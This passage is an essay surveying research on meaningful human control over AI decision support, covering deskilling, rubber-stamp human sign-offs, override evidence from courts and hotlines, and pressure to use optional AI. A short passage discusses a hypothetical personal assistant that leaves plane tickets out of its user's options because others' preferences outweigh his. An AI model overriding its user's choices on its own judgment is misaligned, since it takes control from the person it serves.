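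Kozlovski (2025) replies in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that this can go too far. A gambler might tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse.

Kozlovski's main concern is that even the right reasons often don't single out a best option, which he calls reasons underdetermination. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and often it doesn't.

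Suppose the benefits office has one emergency grant left this month. One family faces eviction, and another has a newborn baby and no heating. The software could take every relevant fact into account and still rank the first family higher only because of a weight its designers chose. The caseworker may reverse the order, but she has no reason to think the ranking is wrong, so she will probably let it stand. In such cases the software settles the choice, even though it tracks the reasons and she is free to ignore it.

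This is also a problem for tracing. If a system recommends patient A over patient B for a transplant and cites A's age, the doctor may be able to confirm that the recommendation does not rest on a bad reason. But she cannot justify choosing A over B, because other facts favour B. And if she cannot see how the system weighed those facts, the choice does not express her own values. Kozlovski suggests that doctors and others in this position may be too perplexed to contest the recommendation.

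He describes several possible responses but leaves the solution to future work. Designers could adopt a more precise but partly arbitrary standard. A person could commit to one option, which the philosopher Ruth Chang believes gives that person a new reason to choose it. The system could also give no recommendation, although it might then be of little use if close cases are common. That drawback seems smaller for decision support than for a self-driving car, because a person will decide anyway. The software could show the caseworker both families, with a note that the ranking depends on a disputed weight.

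### Losing autonomy in one's own field

Control can also weaken over the years. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) focuses on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular area of skill. A doctor could lose it in diagnosis but keep it everywhere else. Some losses are harmless, such as the decline in mental arithmetic since calculators came into use. *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) also holds that autonomy varies with the setting. A driver, for instance, needs a licence but can then choose where to go.

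Buijsman and colleagues hold that autonomy in a field requires competence and values of one's own. Competence depends partly on noticing when a tool fails. A radiologist can see when a patient in an MRI scanner stops holding his breath, and pilots learn what each warning light means. AI systems give few such signs, as Lange also observes. After years of relying on the score, the caseworker may also lack the skill to decide without it.

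People can also absorb a system's values without noticing. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it did not. Someone who doesn't know that her values have shifted cannot ask whether she accepts the change. For example, a caseworker might come to see missed appointments as a sign of dishonesty because the score always rises with them.

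Most of the remedies Buijsman and colleagues propose change the working arrangements rather than the algorithm. The software could warn users when a case differs greatly from its training data, or point to evidence for another conclusion. For example, NarxCare, which predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted, counts painkillers bought for pets. A note marking veterinary prescriptions would prompt the doctor to look again. Buijsman and colleagues expect less from current methods of explaining AI outputs, because in the studies they review, explanations did not help users tell wrong outputs from right ones. In the eight-file office, the hour and the phone may therefore matter more than the list of records on the screen.

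They also recommend giving people and software separate tasks. In a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined scans independently, and patients had further tests if either flagged possible cancer. This saved work and improved detection, and the radiologist kept practising the whole task because she saw no recommendation from the AI. A benefits agency could similarly have caseworkers assess files before they see a score, and send disagreements to a colleague. Where separate tasks are impractical, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI and pauses that prompt users to reflect. Evidence for the warnings, practice sessions and pauses is still limited.

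These remedies do little good if refusing is risky. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licences or face prosecution. On this view, freedom to refuse still matters, because without it even a skilled doctor who gets a good warning may not dare to act on that warning.

### Assistants that act for their users

Personal AI assistants go beyond decision support by planning and carrying out actions for a user, such as answering email, buying plane tickets or negotiating contracts. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, try to turn the four properties into requirements for these assistants. The user should know what the assistant must and must not do, and should be able to follow and question its plans. The user or someone else should be able to intervene, and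 the user should learn what a course of action will lead to.

These requirements conflict with what makes an assistant useful. An assistant that follows its user's present wishes is easy to understand but may keep him in bad habits. It may serve him better by doing what he would want if he knew more, but then he will find it hard to tell its good ideas from its mistakes, and checking every step would remove most of the benefit. The limits should also depend on the stakes. An assistant that pursues short-term gains does little harm in a game, but in a job negotiation it might accept a well-paid position with no prospects.

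The theory also allows for someone other than the user to have control. Kuilman and colleagues imagine an assistant that leaves plane tickets out of a user's travel options because other people's preferences outweigh his wish to arrive quickly. The assistant might be under meaningful human control, but not the user's. The same could be true of the chatbot that advises the woman about her knee.

Kuilman and colleagues give no firm answer to the question in their title. When they wrote, companies had described these assistants too vaguely for anyone to determine their limits, and users differ in what they want and can understand. The paper also leaves open whether the theory can help people who use an assistant only because others do.

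### Vagueness, measurement and ordinary offices

Critics say that meaningful human control is ill-defined, takes no account of how operations work and gives designers no concrete guidance. Kozlovski grants that the theory does not specify whether a person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner workings or only needs to know how it usually behaves. He considers this vagueness intentional, because the theory has to fit many kinds of system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reply that the more a system has of any of their four properties, the more control people have over it. They say that a system completely lacking one of the properties is not under meaningful control, though having all four does not guarantee it, and that how much is enough depends on the setting.

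This is enough to compare two offices, or to condemn the one with eighty files. It is less helpful for an office with twenty-five files a day and a morning's training, where the agency could declare its own arrangements sufficient.

Tracking is hard to measure because it concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. An agency could give caseworkers pairs of files that differ only in whether they contain an explanatory letter, and count how often the decisions differ. It could also ask staff what the score leaves out and who is responsible for errors. These tests would reveal the worst failures, but they cannot show which reasons ought to change the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree about which reasons those are.

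Others find the demand for control too strong. Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets without human input or oversight at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept part of this, because their theory does not require anyone to be present during an attack. They accept that future weapons might be both highly autonomous and under control, but doubt that today's commanders understand such systems well enough.

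Ordinary offices may never have met these conditions either. Long before risk scores, hurried officials applied rules they only partly understood, and so many people shaped each decision that it was hard to say who was responsible. A defender of this view can reply that those offices were badly controlled too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also argue that AI raises special concern because the acceptable arrangements societies have found for medicine and aviation safety do not transfer easily to software that learns, is hard to explain and affects people who never chose to use it.

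Still, a claimant should compare the score with what the agency would have done without it. If the same caseworker would still have eighty files, removing the software would not give her time to read his letter. She needs more time for each file, and she doesn't get it by being allowed to ignore the score.

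## The view that a human sign-off is often empty, and the record in real institutions

Sceptics think a human sign-off often does no more than let an agency say truthfully that a person makes every decision. An agency can say this even if it gives each caseworker eighty files a day. Sceptics accept that a caseworker with enough time, training and nerve could control the outcome. But they say that institutions rarely provide those conditions, that people tend to check the software badly even with them, and that the promise of a human check helps agencies adopt software they should have rejected.

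*De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) retells an example from the researcher Antonio Aloisi. An airline's algorithm had sold more tickets than the plane had seats, and staff were there to sort out the problem. They gave the last two seats to the first two people on the waiting list without considering anyone's circumstances, because they had to follow the procedure. Aloisi thinks regulators like human oversight partly because checking that a named person is present takes far less work than showing that a system does not discriminate.

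### What policies ask of the reviewer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) tested this suspicion by examining the policies that call for oversight. (He is not the Green who wrote about moral deskilling.) He collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of policy guidance, and 10 manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare.

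Twenty of the laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Green considers this the weakest protection, since it does not cover decision support, and an agency can avoid it in other cases by hiring someone to click "approve". Many of these laws also let people ask for human review afterwards, but people have to know that they can ask, and they may already have lost money by the time they do.

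Another fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion. The maker of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, tells staff to use their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate. Green replies that people are bad at judging when an override is appropriate. In the research he reviews, much of it experimental, they reject good advice and follow bad advice.

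The remaining seven policies require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines it precisely, but under all of them the reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand it, and weigh everything else that matters. Green accepts these aims but doubts that agencies can achieve them. Explanations sometimes make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Even a reviewer who does not defer to the software may start to give risk more weight than other considerations because the screen displays it.

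The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes. Green adds that judging whether a prediction is sound is harder than making one.

This last step is weaker than it seems, because the letter about the sister's loan lets the caseworker catch an error even if she is a worse forecaster than the score. Only evidence from real offices can show whether staff have such information and use it well.

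### How a human check can protect the tool

Green also argues that these policies do harm even when people follow them properly, because they make doubtful software look safe. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS when sentencing. The court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness. It required a written list of these concerns to accompany the score and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

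Green finds this circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so courts have no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any. He concludes that a court unwilling to let COMPAS decide alone had little evidence that adding a judge would make it safe.

Agencies can also cite the software to defend staff decisions and cite staff review to defend the software. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to give job-seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the service called the output a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

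Green thinks institutions should improve untrustworthy software or stop using it, and he would think so even if human reviewers were perfect. Perfect reviewers would remove the false matches from police face recognition, but for people who object to police scanning crowds at all, that would only make the practice harder to oppose.

### What the person is there for

Judging whether a reviewer does her job requires knowing what the job is, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers rarely specify it. The paper lists nine possible roles for the person: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons, treating the decision subject with dignity, bearing responsibility, showing that something has been done, slowing the process down, preserving a job, and connecting the software with its users.

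Only some of these roles concern accuracy. An official who explains a refusal and listens to the answer may help the claimant even if no decision changes. A person placed there as a symbol of official concern can fulfil that role without reading anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are there as symbols.

"Humans in the Loop" calls the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old way of dividing work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to handle the unusual cases that software handles poorly, and they expect the strengths of both. But adding automation changes the person's work. For example, she may now have to stay alert through hundreds of routine cases, which people do badly.

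One of the nine roles can be especially unfair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares an operator blamed for a system she barely controlled to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic failings but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident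 would have been minor. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Crootof and colleagues describe a later case from the US Navy, in which the destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards, and an indicator showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

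These were control systems rather than decision aids, but a person who acts on a recommendation can be blamed in the same way. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", the vendors also blamed the officers, and the department disciplined a detective and his commander. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserves some of the blame because he could have investigated properly, but he had not chosen to give the police such an unreliable tool.

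*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways such arrangements fail. It likewise finds that many failures are outside the human's control, and it warns lawmakers against scapegoating that person.

### Overseeing the tool instead of the file

Green wants to move the main safeguard to the point where an agency decides whether to use a tool at all. Under his proposal, the agency would first have to show in writing that the tool suits the decision. It could not use tools that violate basic rights, however accurate they are. For other tools, the software's role would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how reliable the software is. Reliable software could mostly handle decisions that need little judgment. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the software is unreliable, people alone would decide. In between, people would decide by default, and the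 agency could add the software only if research showed that it helped them.

The agency would also have to test the combination of person and software before using it, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. Under such a rule, a benefits agency would have had to find out whether caseworkers with eighty files notice explanatory letters, and publish the answer, before any claimant lost money.

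Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that the answer lies in institutions but gives more attention to the overseers. He separates people who help make a decision, such as the caseworker, from people who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Both groups may lack skill or have bad incentives. The caseworker may have too little time to form her own view, and an auditor may go easy on a company that could hire him again. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build a fuller classification on Laux's distinction.

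Laux draws his solution from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials will sometimes fail, which is why they have elections, courts and juries of twelve. He applies six such principles to oversight: written justification, limited terms, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability before courts, and transparency. These have drawbacks. For example, rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but less experienced. The European Commission's draft AI Act required two people to confirm identifications by certain biometric systems. Laux notes that having two people may guard against a corrupt colleague, but two are too few to gain much from pooling their judgment.

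In *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026), Isabella Banks concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for judges alone. In a later essay, *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), she argues that professionals develop expertise through their dealings with colleagues, developers and the people they serve. A caseworker who used to ask a colleague about a strange deposit may stop asking once a screen gives her a number. If Banks is right, an agency could train each caseworker carefully and still weaken oversight by reducing how often they talk to each other. She presents this as a likely effect of AI rather than a measured one.

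The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights partly agrees with the sceptics. In a September 2026 report, quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), it says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission, practical power and enough time to act on their own judgment.

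Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, sees the same problem but proposes the opposite remedy. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He thinks decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. That could make sense for a tool with a proven record, but it would have been disastrous in Detroit.

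Institutional oversight has weaknesses too. Laux points out that people can fairly easily agree that a tool should not injure anyone, but find it much harder to agree on a test of whether reviewers protect fundamental rights. An agency that runs its own trials also has an interest in passing them. Approving a tool in general does not help a man whose letter goes unread, so someone still needs to look at his file.

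### Judges who override a great deal

American bail hearings provide some of the best field evidence, and it does not show judges rubber-stamping scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime and flags the risk of violence. The judge saw the assessment in only some cases, and could disregard it when deciding whether to release the person without a deposit or impose cash bail.

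*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from the trial and found that providing the assessment had little overall impact on the judge's decisions. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider literature and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

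So the score did not replace human judgment in Dane County. But because it changed few decisions, it could not have improved many. Green found the same difficulty in *Loomis*.

Judges elsewhere responded more, and to the recommendations themselves as well as the information. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Where the recommendation was lenient, lenient bail decisions rose by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an account of the research, stresses that recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risks stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the official advice if a released defendant commits a crime. These judges may have used the algorithm to avoid blame, unlike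 Elish's operators, who took the blame for a machine.

Elections have a similar influence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges were legally free to override the recommendations throughout, but doing so just before the vote put their re-election at greater risk.

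In Dane County, overriding the tool seems to have made decisions better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that the tool's recommendations alone generally performed worse than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge had seen the assessment.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), an earlier paper by the economists who studied elections, found the opposite for most judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The economists could not simply compare misconduct rates, because a judge who releases very few people will see little misconduct however poor her judgment is. They instead compared each judge with a hypothetical alternative that released the same share of defendants but chose them by risk score. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the economists estimated it using the court's almost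 random assignment of cases to judges.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The better and weaker judges had similar experience and politics, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also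 became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

This finding supports Green's claim that discretion often makes decisions worse, although the Dane County result counts against that claim. Green also cites evidence that American judges frequently override recommendations to release, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But the finding does not support the idea that the sign-off is empty, because these judges changed many outcomes, mostly for the worse. The 10% also show that a person's unaided judgment of the relevant facts can beat a good algorithm, at least at predicting misconduct. Because the comparison keeps each judge's release rate fixed, it does not test whether the court was detaining too many people.

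Doctors have a similarly mixed record when they depart from written guidelines, which raise the same problem as AI advice. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat were not justified by how patients respond to treatment. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

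### A hotline where staff caught wrong scores

Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline accidentally produced the best evidence against the sceptics. Since August 2016, its call workers have seen a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children in a case will come to the welfare system's attention again or be removed from home. The workers decide whether to open an investigation, but if a child's predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, they need a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

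For a time, a database fault made the software read some facts about families as zero and display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. The tool had changed the workers' behaviour overall, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they had to ask a supervisor to depart from it.

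This is close to what the permissive view of control predicts, which is that people override bad advice more often than good advice. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history could strike them as odd. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that many of the errors were small. The study compares wrong scores with corrected ones, and a corrected score can still be a poor guide to whether a particular child is in danger. The study shows that staff can notice when software has processed a file incorrectly, which is a narrower skill than noticing that its method of prediction is unsound.

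Staff may also correct errors in one direction only. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study from Maryland, where clerical mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but, for violent offences, were more likely to follow those that were too low.

Unlike the workers in the eighty-file office, the hotline's workers had information that didn't come from the score and a recognised way to disagree with it. Both differences matter to the theory of meaningful human control. Requiring a supervisor's approval made overriding the score harder, but it also made overrides a normal part of the job.

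### Fraud accusations, job-seekers and faces

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud without a human decision. The system flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked, accused those who did not reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. Crootof and colleagues cite these figures as a warning against leaving people out. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

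The reviewers apparently prevented a great many false accusations, though the comparison is rough because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest. But almost half of the people accused of fraud after a human review were innocent, so the review gave only weak assurance that an accusation was correct.

Override rates are rarely published, but one is available for Poland's job centres. From 2014, the centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons it gave included lack of time and fear of supervisors, so the low rate does not show that clerks agreed with the profiles.

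Police officers in London had to judge whether live face-recognition matches were correct. Green cites an independent study that found the officers believed matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Nobody had ordered them to trust the system, but unlike the hotline workers, they had little to go on besides two images and the fact that the system had matched them.

### When a decision takes seconds

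Some reviews are too short for the reviewer to exercise judgment. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described how the American health insurer used a simple matching rule in software to flag claims in which a test did not match its list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctors had full authority to reject the software's suggestions, but that was not enough time to read a medical file. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

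The most serious allegations of empty sign-off concern war. *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that about one identification in ten was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

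If the officers' account is right, the review consisted of checking that the target was male, which would catch the error of marking a woman and almost nothing else. A male civilian with a militant's name or old telephone would remain a target. Guillaud makes the same complaint about operators who receive a machine's proposal to engage a target and have little evidence to refute it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive sets no minimum time for a review. Because it covers weapon systems, it offers little guidance on software that only proposes names to a person who then orders the strike by other means, though that person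 may depend on the software just as heavily.

### What an override rate leaves out

Green reports that European and British data protection guidance suggests treating a decision as solely automated if staff almost always agree with the software. Frequent agreement is a reasonable warning sign, but staff may agree either because they defer to the software or because its advice is good.

Suppose each decision has a right answer and two possible outcomes, so that overriding a wrong recommendation fixes it and overriding a right one spoils it. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of those that staff override, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they override. Then

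$$\text{override rate}=eh+(1-e)f$$

$$\text{final error rate}=e(1-h)+(1-e)f$$

Two invented offices with 1,000 files each can have the same override rate and very different results:

| | Good score, alert staff | Poor score, careless staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 40 | 15 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 10 | 35 |
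| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 320 |

The careless staff override one file in twenty regardless of its contents, and they leave claimants slightly worse off than if they had always followed the poor score. In general, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Requiring a higher override rate would not help here, because the bail judges whose overrides were worse than a coin toss would already meet that requirement.

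The override rate is sometimes useful. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of recruitment in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. But the researchers learned this by following the employees, and could not have learned it from the number of overrides alone.

To tell whether staff follow a tool out of deference or because its advice is good, an agency first needs to know how often the tool is wrong. It could have independent reviewers decide a random sample of files without seeing the tool's score, then report separately how often staff override right and wrong recommendations. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for this review because many people never appeal.

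It would also help to record what the caseworker intended to do before she saw the score. If she had already decided to stop the payments, the score of 87 did not change her mind. If she had decided to continue them and changed her mind within seconds of seeing the score, it probably did. Logs of which documents she opened would show whether she could have had a reason for the change. Withholding the score from a random selection of files, as in Dane County, would show its effect across the office. The office could also plant a few errors in the scores to repeat deliberately the test that happened by accident in Allegheny County, provided someone corrected them before any claimant was harmed.

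Some outcomes remain hidden even then. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a detained one would have. An insurer may never learn what happened to a patient who went without a test. Agencies should also publish how much time and paperwork an override takes and whether it must be explained to a supervisor, since clerks who fear a reprimand may agree with scores they know to be wrong. And they should measure each decision-maker separately, because an average for the mid-Atlantic court would have shown that overriding did harm but hidden the one judge in ten whose overrides helped.

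## The view that an optional aid becomes hard to refuse and serves people unequally

Some of the Polish clerks who could have changed a job-seeker's profile left it alone because they feared their supervisors. On another view of control, similar pressure can arise without a supervisor. Once enough people use an optional aid, anyone who declines it is at a disadvantage, even if no rule forbids declining. The disadvantage is hardest on people with little to fall back on, who also suffer most when the aid is wrong.

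People who hold this view reject a step in London and Heidari's argument about optional aids, that a user can still do everything she could do before the aid arrived. For example, before a benefits office buys a risk score, a caseworker judges files unaided because she has no alternative. Afterwards, she can judge them unaided only by declining to use the score, and if a claim she approved turns out to be fraudulent, her manager can ask why she didn't check it. London and Heidari hold her social conditions fixed, but here the aid's arrival changes them.

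### How an extra option can do harm

Standard microeconomics is committed to the claim that more choice is always better than less, according to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of course notes. Nobody has to take an extra option, so someone who doesn't want it seems to lose nothing. For a person who never chooses wrongly, the assumption amounts to this:

$$\text{value of having an option}=\max(0,\ \text{value of using it})$$

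In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that more choice is not always better. One of his examples is a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the shop's safe. Being able to open it would make him a more attractive target for robbers, even if he knew when to open it. The economist Thomas Schelling had already found the same thing in bargaining, where a union leader whose members refuse any pay cut is in a stronger position than one who is free to offer a cut.

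The philosopher David Velleman applied these ideas to assisted dying. In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), he accepts that helping some patients to die is justified, but opposes giving patients a general right to choose it. He assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so his argument does not depend on anyone making a mistake.

His simplest example is a dinner invitation. Before you invite me, I am absent from your table by default. Afterwards I can come or refuse, but I can no longer be absent without choosing to be. I might prefer coming to refusing and still wish you had never asked. Asking first whether I would like an invitation puts me in much the same position.

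Velleman thinks that offering a patient death would similarly stop him from staying alive by default. Other people would see his survival as his own choice and could expect him to justify it. A later critical article, *‘Alive by default’* (2019), calls the people he would have to satisfy his "epistemic peers". Someone who is very ill may have little left to enjoy except other people's company, so he has good reason to care whether they find him reasonable. They may also be bearing the cost of his care. Even if they never mention it, he can guess what they think. He might then rationally choose to die, although he would have been best off without the offer. Velleman compares this to duelling, where a man may accept a challenge only because people would despise him for declining.

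Velleman denies that this is paternalism. A paternalist withholds an option because people might use it badly, whereas Velleman objects that the offer itself does harm.

Parts of this argument apply to decision support. Once the caseworker can consult the score, not consulting it becomes a choice that her colleagues can ask her to defend. Similarly, if the agency invites claimants to speed up their claims by letting software read their bank accounts, a claimant who would rather not may worry that refusing will look like an admission. The stakes are much lower than in Velleman's case, though, and the caseworker may have an easy answer, such as "I read the whole file". In an office that distrusts the score, the colleague who used it would have to explain why.

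An unused option can also help the person who declines it. A BMJ blog post discusses the writer Melanie Reid, who wants to live but would feel trapped if assisted dying were unavailable. Because she could end her life, carrying on is her choice. A doctor who could consult an AI system but chooses not to might likewise feel more responsible for the diagnosis she makes, and be glad of that.

Velleman also accepts that harm to some people doesn't settle whether to offer a choice. Patients have the right to refuse treatment, and having to decide may hurt some of them as much as an offer of euthanasia would. He would keep that right anyway, because people are entitled not to have others drug or cut them against their will. So even if optional AI burdens some of those who decline it, its benefits or other people's right to use it may matter more.

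### From smart drugs to indirect coercion

Velleman's patient is under pressure because of what others think of him, but workers can also come under pressure because of what others achieve. Ethicists have discussed this for years in connection with "smart drugs", such as the stimulants some students take to concentrate. Erler, who with others defended Theodore's reliance on an adviser, reviews the debate in *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism* (2020). An employer who requires staff to take a drug, openly or through hints, coerces them directly. Coercion is indirect if the drug raises output and the employer simply hires the most productive applicants. Everyone who wants the job is then under pressure to take the drug, except perhaps those talented enough to stay ahead without it.

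Erler also separates cases by how bad the alternatives are. Coercion is "unconditional" if nobody could reasonably expect a person to accept the alternatives, as when refusing means prison. It is "conditional" if the person has an acceptable alternative, such as another career. Many cases fall in between. If students could no longer get a degree without the drug, some people would say the students had no reasonable alternative, and others would point to careers that don't require a degree. On Erler's account, someone who can't afford the drug falls behind but is not coerced, because she couldn't comply even if she wanted to.

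The benefits office could coerce the caseworker directly by ordering her to open the score, or indirectly if her manager ranked staff by files closed per day and colleagues who relied on the score closed more. Erler relies mainly on the right to bodily integrity when he objects to most direct coercion to take drugs. That objection doesn't apply to an AI system, because it doesn't enter anyone's body. The caseworker instead risks losing skill, independence or the satisfaction of doing the work herself.

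People can feel this pressure even if the aid doesn't work. Erler points out that students could feel obliged to take a useless stimulant if they believed it helped their rivals. Some researchers quoted in The Conversation's *Put down the smart drugs* similarly complained that hype about such products adds to the pressure to use them.

### Two analysts and one promotion

A simple model with invented numbers shows when this pressure leaves people worse off. Two equally good analysts compete for a promotion worth 10 to each of them. Either may use an AI system, but if she does, she will practise less and understand her own conclusions less well, a loss of independence that counts as 2 on the same scale. If both use it or neither does, each has a 50% chance of promotion. If only one uses it, her chance is 80% and her rival's is 20%.

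If both analysts abstain, each can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5. If both use the aid, the odds are still even but each loses 2 by using it, so each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If only one uses it, she can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and the other can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2. The last row of the table adds a benefit of 3 that a user gets whether or not she wins, such as more interesting work or fewer late nights.

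| One analyst's expected payoff | Rival abstains | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| She abstains | 5 | 2 |
| She uses AI, with no other benefit | 6 | 3 |
| She uses AI, with a benefit of 3 | 9 | 6 |

Without the benefit, she does better by using the system whatever her rival does. She gets 6 instead of 5 if her rival abstains, and 3 instead of 2 if her rival uses it. The same is true for her rival, so both use it and get 3, though they would each get 5 if both abstained. A promise to abstain wouldn't hold unless someone enforced it, because each would gain by breaking it.

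With the benefit, the competitive pressure is exactly as strong, but both now end up with 6, which is better than the 5 they would get by abstaining. In general, let *V* be the value of the promotion, *p* a sole user's chance of winning it, *c* the cost of using the system and *b* the benefit. Each analyst uses it if

$$b+\left(p-\tfrac12\right)V>c$$

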